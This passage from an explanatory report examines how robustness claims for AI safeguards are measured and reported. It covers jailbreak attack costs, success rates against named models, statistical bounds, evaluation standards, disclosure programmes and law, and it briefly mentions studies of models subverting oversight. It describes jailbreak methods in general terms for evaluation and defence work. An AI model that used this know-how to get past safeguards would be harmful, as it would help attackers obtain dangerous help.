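This produced nearly identical copies of all 100 pictures, which satisfies any reading of "a significant fraction". Carlini put the cost of rented computing at under $20. A separate attack used a weakness in the random-number generator to predict the random sign flips, but the challenge page rightly calls that an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the method.

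By Carlini's account, the paper's senior author, Sanjeev Arora, replied that nobody had intended InstaHide as mission-critical encryption and that the attack was not yet cost-effective in the intended settings. The revised paper says that InstaHide is not designed to be as strong as RSA, a limit that Carlini says the original never mentioned. Both replies were possible because the original claim didn't specify an attacker's budget. If it had stated that recovering the pictures would cost at least, say, $10,000, the attack would have refuted it, and the inventors could not have argued about what they meant.

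Carlini's complaint is slightly too harsh, at least on the revised paper. In it, Huang and colleagues conjecture that someone with all the encodings would find it hard to tell which ones came from the same picture. This claim was falsifiable, though they gave no number for "hard", and the attack's neural network provides evidence against it by identifying encodings of the same picture. Their security argument also assumes the attacker has every encoding, so the challenge was a fair test of it.

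InstaHide still won second place in the Bell Labs Prize about a month after the attack appeared. Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* reports a $50,000 award and 208 entries. Arora's team had told the committee about the attack, so solving a challenge evidently doesn't end a dispute by itself.

It did lead to more precise claims about particular versions of InstaHide. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* showed that randomly altering each picture before mixing stopped the first attack, then presented a new attack that recovered pictures despite this change.

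If nobody had solved the challenge, that would have been some evidence that InstaHide was secure, but its strength would have depended on who had tried. Böhme notes that a system can look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. A cash prize gives people a reason, and he suggests treating a bug bounty as an economic guarantee, since it shows how much a company can offer for a flaw without anyone reporting one.

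### Rewriting a slogan

The claim that a filter "blocks all known jailbreaks" is almost impossible to refute, though it sounds strong. If a new jailbreak gets through, it doesn't count against the claim because it wasn't known. Once the developer has trained the filter to catch it, the claim is true again. At best, the claim describes a static evaluation, and only if the developer publishes the list of jailbreaks and says what "blocks" means.

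A refutable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> Until the end of 2027, no single jailbreak text will get version 2.1 of this assistant to give detailed help with more than 5% of the harmful chemistry questions in a sealed pool. This holds for any attacker who knows how the filter works, has an ordinary chat account that the company has agreed not to close, and uses at most 10,000 queries and 100 hours to develop the text.

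The developer would also have to publish the scoring rules. For example, the rules could allow one attempt per request and count an answer as detailed help if two independent chemists agree that it contains at least half the steps on a checklist written beforehand.

The claim fails if the chemists find detailed help in 19 or more of 200 answers. For this test, an attacker who has stayed within the limits hands over a finished text, and a tester adds it to 200 requests drawn at random from the pool, which the attacker has never seen. The claim allows an average of 10 such answers, and if the true rate were exactly 5%, 19 or more would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents an argument about whether a result like 13 is enough to refute the claim.

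Fresh requests matter because an attacker who tries many texts on the same 200 questions will probably find one that happens to work on them. An attack that takes 50,000 queries or writes a different text for each request would not refute the claim, and a customer worried about such attacks can see from the wording that they aren't covered.

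## Stating robustness as the cost of an attack

A claim that a filter withstands 10,000 queries gives a customer no information about an attacker who can afford 20,000. A developer can avoid choosing a limit by fixing the success rate and reporting what an attacker has to spend to reach it. This is the cost to break, and it can be in money, computation or expert time. Let $M(a,D)$ again be the success rate of attack $a$ on defence $D$, and let $\mathcal{A}(T)$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows at any budget. The cost of reaching success rate $p$ is then

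$$C(p)=\min\{\text{cost}(a):\ a\in\mathcal{A}(T),\ M(a,D)\ge p\}.$$

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cryptography, where a system's work factor is the computational effort an attacker needs to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible keys, and an attacker who tries them one by one needs about $2^{127}$ attempts on average. At a trillion attempts per second, that takes more than five billion billion years. The attacker could guess the key on the first try, but the chance is too small to rely on. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user.

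Designers of AI defences have no such setting to adjust. No formula connects the number of refusal examples in a model's training to the attacker's expenses, so researchers have to measure the cost by running attacks. Since they can't try every attack, they measure the cost of the cheapest one they have found. Like robust accuracy, this figure can only fall as testers find better attacks.

### Computation

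Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. Counting operations makes it possible to compare very different attacks, whereas counting queries treats a step that runs the model once the same as one that runs it more than a hundred times.

They run an attack on $n$ harmful requests and stop on each request when the attack succeeds. For every number of steps $\lambda$, they then calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation it has used:

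$$R(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i\le\lambda],\qquad \bar{C}(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i)}c_t$$

Here $t_i$ is the step at which the attack first succeeds on request $i$, and $c_t$ is the computation in step $t$. The risk-compute curve plots $R$ against $\bar{C}$. The compute to 50% risk is the value of $\bar{C}$ at which $R$ first reaches one half.

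In one of their results, the automated string search GCG succeeded on 73% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, within ten steps, and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 94%. These rates make the model look badly protected against both attacks, but they don't show how much more compute GCG required. To reach 50% risk, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, more than 17 times the 23 trillion that the templates needed.

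The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret. Moving from the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the seven-billion one raised the computation needed for GCG 20-fold and for the template attack only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG, but most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large, which would take more computation per step even if the model resisted no better. Their totals also include the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that checks every answer. Against the smallest target, the judge accounts for nearly all the computation in the template attack, which helps explain why that attack's total grew so little.

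Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite when it hasn't reached 50% after ten steps. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so an infinite cost means only that a very short run wasn't enough. The finite costs are also tiny. A complete GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. None of these costs would deter anyone, but the curves are useful for comparing attacks.

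### Expert time

Counting operations leaves out the attacker's own work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system tested. A pass-or-fail score would therefore have shown no progress, but the times showed some. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

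Attack times also vary widely between systems of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported times of roughly 30 minutes to 5 hours for different companies' latest models. On a single model, attacks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a company that quotes only its biology figure is describing its best-defended area.

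Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and two problems with the figures support this. In the 10-minute case, the tester used a jailbreak that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time its inventor spent, whereas the later system required a new jailbreak. Each figure also comes from a single search, and how long a search takes depends heavily on luck. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any given minute, one success after 7 hours would be consistent with an average anywhere from 2 hours to about 280.

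How much an hour of work achieves also depends on the attacker's skill and methods. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists, and Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. The 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's newer classifiers in the study by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) are a total for many people who didn't find a universal jailbreak, so dividing them by AISI's 7 hours wouldn't give a ratio of robustness.

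### Money

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness in dollars. For the July 2026 edition, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than $10^8$ ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester chose. They left out attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's answers, because running these on so many requests would have cost too much.

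A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Each domain had 72 requests. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests and tried only the remaining combinations on all 72.

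| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The costs of $58 and $278 are the total spent testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies totals of about $3,700 and $5,000. Gemini's average is based on only 18 successes, so random sampling alone leaves it uncertain, between roughly $180 and $440. That range is still far from either neighbouring figure in the table.

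Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. More of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains. But on each model, the expert did best in largely the same domains as random search, so the expert didn't uncover a new kind of weakness. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model or domain, and an attacker who did could probably find even more that work.

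The dollar figure depends heavily on assumptions about what the attacker does. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cybersecurity. The technical report's appendix puts the same cost at $206 for an attacker who screens candidates and confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, and at $954 for one who confirms every candidate. These two estimates also account for many of the successful jailbreaks being variations on the same idea. The three figures span a 40-fold range for one model in one domain, although Timm and colleagues found that such choices didn't change the order of the models.

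FAR.AI's announcement also overstates one result. It describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but neither the random nor the expert search found a universal biology jailbreak for that model. All the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it, and FAR.AI acknowledges that they aren't market prices.

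### What a thousand failures show

The figure of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a search that found nothing. If a share $p$ of all combinations worked, the chance that $n$ random draws would miss every one of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%$$

Statisticians call the shortcut $p\approx 3/n$ the rule of three. In a space of $10^8$ combinations, a bound of 0.3% still permits about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true bound could be higher or lower, because Timm and colleagues drew equally from each of 23 main strategies instead of uniformly from the whole space. The judge also tends to miss successful attacks, which weakens the bound further.

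Timm and colleagues turn this bound into a cost by assuming that working jailbreaks are as common as it allows and calculating what a random search would then cost on average. They report 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. That wording is too strong, because the calculation gives an average and a lucky attacker would spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random search would take about 333 draws on average, but one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35, at about a tenth of the average cost.

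The same $14,200 figure appears for every combination of model and domain where the random search failed, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude is better protected in biology than Grok.

The bound also doesn't cover attackers who don't draw at random. On the two weaker models, an expert's choices were 12 and 26 times as likely to work as random draws. That expert's 500 choices also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more reassuring than the failure of the random draws because the same choices had worked so well on the weaker models. But this result covers only one expert using one set of building blocks. The leaderboard leaves out automated searches like the one that broke Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers for $330, so $14,000 is not a minimum price for breaking a well-defended model.

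### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a system only if attackers can't make many attempts. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.1\%$, the chance of at least one success in $k=1{,}000$ attempts is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no successes and reporting a rate of zero.

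If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. If each attempt costs $c$, the average cost of a success is therefore $c/p$. At 5 cents per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, a success costs $50 on average.

In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the testing company Gray Swan publishes its results, put the chance of a single attempt getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are rarely independent. Some requests are much harder to get answered than others, as with the prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker who needs one particular answer may have to try far more often. The AI company may also close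 the attacker's account before the fiftieth attempt.

Sometimes an attacker can get a harmful answer just by repeating a request, without any jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times in plain form. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### Attackers who copy or go elsewhere

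Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do the work of finding it, since others can copy it. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill, whose only cost was the time it took to copy a text, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

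This objection is strongest for models that people have already downloaded and for developers who don't respond to jailbreaks. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak once it becomes public, so the finder gets only a few days or weeks of access. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters, as do the resources needed to find it.

Some proposals for rating jailbreaks emphasise qualities other than the effort needed to find them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that took a team months to find could still be graded most severe on all three.

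Attackers can also choose which model to attack. FAR.AI argues that the leading models' collective security depends heavily on the weakest one attackers can access. Someone who would accept help from any of the four models on the leaderboard faces a minimum cost of $58, however much the other models' developers spend on safeguards. Newer models don't necessarily raise that minimum. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this Chinese model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the requests used one reusable bypass.

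The argument assumes that the least protected model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If only the best-protected models can help with a dangerous task, their safeguards still determine how much the task costs an attacker. AISI defends strong safeguards on these grounds. It expects models with a given ability to keep getting cheaper to build, so poorly protected models will eventually have that ability too. Protecting the most capable models in the meantime gives governments and companies time to prepare.

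Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude instead that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible. This works against attackers who want a profit, because they will give up when an attack costs more than it earns. It is less reassuring for weapons of mass destruction, because $14,000 is a small sum for an organised group and the damage could be enormous. But finding a jailbreak is only one of the costs of making a weapon. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers they got were accurate, so a jailbreak that succeeds on the leaderboard may not give an attacker working instructions.

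### Why a cost needs a date

Attacks require less human effort when AI systems take over work that experts used to do. In 2025, agents broke image defences on *AutoAdvExBench* that would each have previously required a specialist to study the code and design an attack. The 37% success rate on that benchmark is now out of date, and by 2026 the agent in *GPT-Red* was outperforming human testers.

Even a moderate rate of decline in the cost of attacks matters for safeguards that have to last. If the cost halved every year, an attack that costs $14,000 today would cost less than $1,000 in four years. An open-weight model released today will still be available then, with the same safeguards.

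Costs can also rise, as they did between the two systems AISI compared, and one update can raise some costs and lower others. The expert-chosen combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. A cost reported for "Grok" without a version number would be wrong for at least one version.

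Unlike measures of computation and expert time, dollar figures also depend on what the company charges for using its model, so a price cut makes the model look less robust even if its safeguards and the available attacks stay the same.

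## Rules for reporting robustness

People who publish a robustness figure rarely have to give a date, the version they tested or the attacker they assumed. Several groups have written rules to change this. The rules differ in what they require, who checks the result and what happens after a safeguard fails.

### Rules for papers

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist in their 2019 advice on testing defences. These are among the items they considered most serious:

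- State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the complete defence, with attacks adapted to it.
- Publish the code and the trained model.
- Report accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the defence can reject inputs, show how the results change as it rejects more of them.
- Check that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, and that a large enough change reduces the classifier to guessing.
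- Describe every attack and its settings.

Publishing code saves critics a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from the 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Some of the checks would have caught known failures. A less prominent one is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. Ensemble Diversity would probably have failed this check, since its accuracy kept falling as Tramèr and colleagues added steps. Sabre, which appeared at a leading conference five years after the checklist, would have failed the check on large changes. Authors and reviewers are free to ignore the checklist, and it includes no procedure for correcting false claims after publication.

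Carlini and colleagues also warn readers not to follow the list blindly, and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They think a useless defence could probably satisfy all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, doesn't satisfy them all.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found such a case for a shorter list, the five warning signs of gradient masking. They cite eight papers that had used the signs as a test, assuming that if a defence showed none of them, its robustness did not come from masking. One such defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns during training how much to add.

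The network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with each pixel allowed to shift by up to 4 steps out of 255. One version of the defence raised this to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had seemed to add about ten percentage points of robustness, but it lowered accuracy under attack by at least six.

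Athalye and colleagues had used the same averaging in the paper that lists the five signs. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding it to the test, though they expect even the longer test to miss some cases. One counterexample doesn't show how often the signs mislead people, but it shows that a pass proves little. Checklists are good at catching carelessness but much worse at revealing that a tester chose the wrong attack. *The Odds are Odd* made a sensible attempt at an adaptive test but chose the wrong attack.

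### Rules for developers

A company that runs a chatbot changes its safeguards often and has reasons to keep some details private, so it can't simply adopt rules written for papers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for such companies:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the company is assuming.
2. List the safeguards.
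3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the reasons.

The second step sorts safeguards into those that stop harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the system (such as account bans), and those that keep the first two kinds working over time. A company that followed this step would have noticed that the tests of Anthropic's classifiers didn't measure how well account monitoring works.

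AISI sets no pass mark, accepts static evaluations as one kind of evidence, and leaves the final decision to the developer. A company could therefore complete all five steps with weak attacks. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses part of this problem with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example accounts for how much effort testers needed to get past the safeguards.

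*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven more specific recommendations. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and report results for each kind of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Companies should also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. The paper's third recommendation is to judge the safeguards separately for each major version of a product, since a company may sell the same model with different protections.

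Companies should specify how safeguards will get stricter as a model becomes more useful to attackers, and how they will reassess those safeguards after new findings. They should also give vetted researchers a less restricted model, and add other oversight when they do.

The third recommendation would have helped readers of the first Constitutional Classifiers study, whose human testers attacked a prototype rather than the more usable version. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI has only sketched how to combine these into a "safeguard level".

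FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes closer to a pass mark. Timm and colleagues list a set of jailbreaks and require that no known or easily found version of them can reliably get actionable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July 2026. Failing shows that a developer left out defences that competitors already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

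The standard covers only static attacks, and its July test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got the model to help with cyberattacks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write the standard.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a trial version of another benchmark, from an industry consortium. It measures the share of safe answers to plain requests, $s_0$, and the share under a standard set of jailbreaks, $s_1$, with the same judge for both. The "resilience gap" is

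$$s_0-s_1.$$

Across 39 text models, the average gap was 19.8 percentage points, and 35 of the models received a lower grade under attack than without one. For five models that also accept images, the average was 25.3 points.

A model can have a small gap because it was already unsafe before the attack. Suppose one model falls from 99% safe answers to 79%, and another from 60% to 55%. The second model's gap is a quarter the size, but it gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under attack. MLCommons also uses only public, widely known jailbreaks, so its evaluation is static. It published the trial results without naming the systems, so customers couldn't use them to choose between products, but it planned public leaderboards for the full version.

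The table compares these rules, with one failure that each would probably have caught and one that it could have missed.

| Rules | Who checks | After a failure | Would probably catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Authors and reviewers | No procedure | Sabre's accuracy under huge changes | A well-run attack of the wrong kind |
| AISI | The developer, with outside help | Reassessment | Untested account bans | Weak attacks offered as evidence |
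| GovAI | The developer or an evaluator | Reassessment and a public update | Results from a prototype | Weaknesses outside biology |
| Timm and colleagues | FAR.AI | A public result, with details sent to the company | Grok 4.5's universal jailbreaks | Automated searches against the target |
| MLCommons | MLCommons | A lower grade, anonymous in the trial | Filters that miss public jailbreaks | Attacks designed for one system |

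None of these groups can make a company withdraw a claim or a product.

### Outside testers

Outside testers have less reason than a developer to stop attacking early, but they usually depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without its usual guardrails. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. METR discloses these conditions at the top of the account, so readers can at least take them into consideration.

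SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, follows a shared standard for evaluators called AEF-1. It tests models in a form as close as possible to what customers will get, and also asks for a version without safety filters to see how much damage a successful jailbreak could do.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something closer to a financial audit. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the leading companies should soon reach the second level, but that the top two aren't yet feasible.

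Two proposals for auditors would improve any robustness claim. First, auditors would disclose financial ties to the company they audit and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Second, they would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. A new filter or model version could then make an old finding lapse without anyone having to refute it.

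Some testers now work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late to catch problems that arise during development, and reveals little about the company's own monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors.

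According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had pledged the same access as employees.

The pilots are also short, and at least two of them study something other than robustness to outside attackers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. A customer couldn't learn from either pilot how hard the product is to jailbreak. But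 Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and testers of safeguards could ask for the same right.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak without having been invited to look for one may have nowhere safe to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they can't see. Anthropic's non-disclosure terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

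Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google says a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because problems of this kind take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms, but the published rules support most of their complaint.

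Anthropic has a more open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it and publish it after agreeing the timing. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged jailbreak, within days of its release. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising and passing on their concerns informally. Nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence should lead to a suspension or how a company could respond to it.

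Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but companies don't have to respond.

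### How much to publish

A working jailbreak can help attackers as soon as it is public, so there is good reason to withhold the exact text until the company has fixed the problem, but not to hide that the safeguard failed. A customer can judge a robustness claim from the version tested, the success rate, the attacker's access and effort, and a general description of the method. Timm and colleagues publish roughly this much. They sent the full version to companies before publication and will give it to governments and established security researchers who ask.

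Permanent secrecy also has drawbacks. The same jailbreak may work on another company's model, and an agreement that forbids the finder from warning that company protects only the company that signed it. Criminals may also find the method on their own.

The 2019 advice to publish the code and the trained model suits image classifiers in research, where a broken defence rarely endangers anyone. Publishing a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons is riskier, because anyone with a copy could search for jailbreaks privately, without risking their account. A company can give vetted outsiders access to the code and model instead.

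The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies already downloaded, so the exact attack method may need to stay private for much longer. But the developer should announce the failure quickly, so that users and other developers stop relying on the safeguard.

### Robustness in law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". It allows for cost and the state of the art, and a company that breaks the rule can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower of the two applies.)

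The law doesn't specify an attacker or a success rate. If the assumptions behind the impossibility theorem for strong watermarks hold, the law can't sensibly require a watermark that nobody can remove. It could still require one that survives ordinary editing, and a regulator might well object to a watermark that disappears after slight cropping.

A voluntary code of practice is supposed to make the duty more concrete. The European Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to finish the code by mid-2026. The Act set the duty to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

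In the US, regulators can act against a false claim under the rules on advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content, and the company had relied on a model trained to classify academic writing. The final order forbids Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

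That case concerned ordinary accuracy, with no attacker involved. The same principle could apply to a company that claims in its advertising that a filter stops jailbreaks after testing it only on old ones. But the order doesn't specify what counts as adequate evidence of robustness, so a company could argue that a static evaluation is enough.

### A short reporting form

A short form could fill several of the gaps these rules leave. The template for STREAM, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, fits on three pages. The form below would accompany a claim that already names the version, attacker, budget and highest permitted success rate. Its entries are invented.

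| Field | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried, including those that failed | Nine methods. Seven never succeeded, one got detailed answers to 2% of requests and one to 4%. | As with RMU, failed attacks are weak evidence if there were only a few. |
| Who attacked, and for how long | Five outside specialists, paid by the company whatever they found, for 400 hours in total. | Hours spent by beginners and by experts aren't equivalent. |
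| Access given | A full description of the filter and chat accounts exempt from bans, but no filter scores or model parameters. | Without it, nobody can tell whether an attack like the one on SelfHash counts as a break. |
| Cost to usefulness | The filter blocks 0.3% of ordinary requests and 6% of legitimate chemistry questions. | A defence can resist attacks at the expense of ordinary tasks, as PIGuard did. |
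| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or as soon as the model, filter or account rules change. | SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that safeguard scores change from one day to the next. |
| How a break will be recorded | An outside reviewer confirms it within 14 days. The company then adds the date and new success rate beside the old figure, and withholds the exact method until it has a fix. | Readers can then see which version each figure describes, which was unclear for Sabre. |
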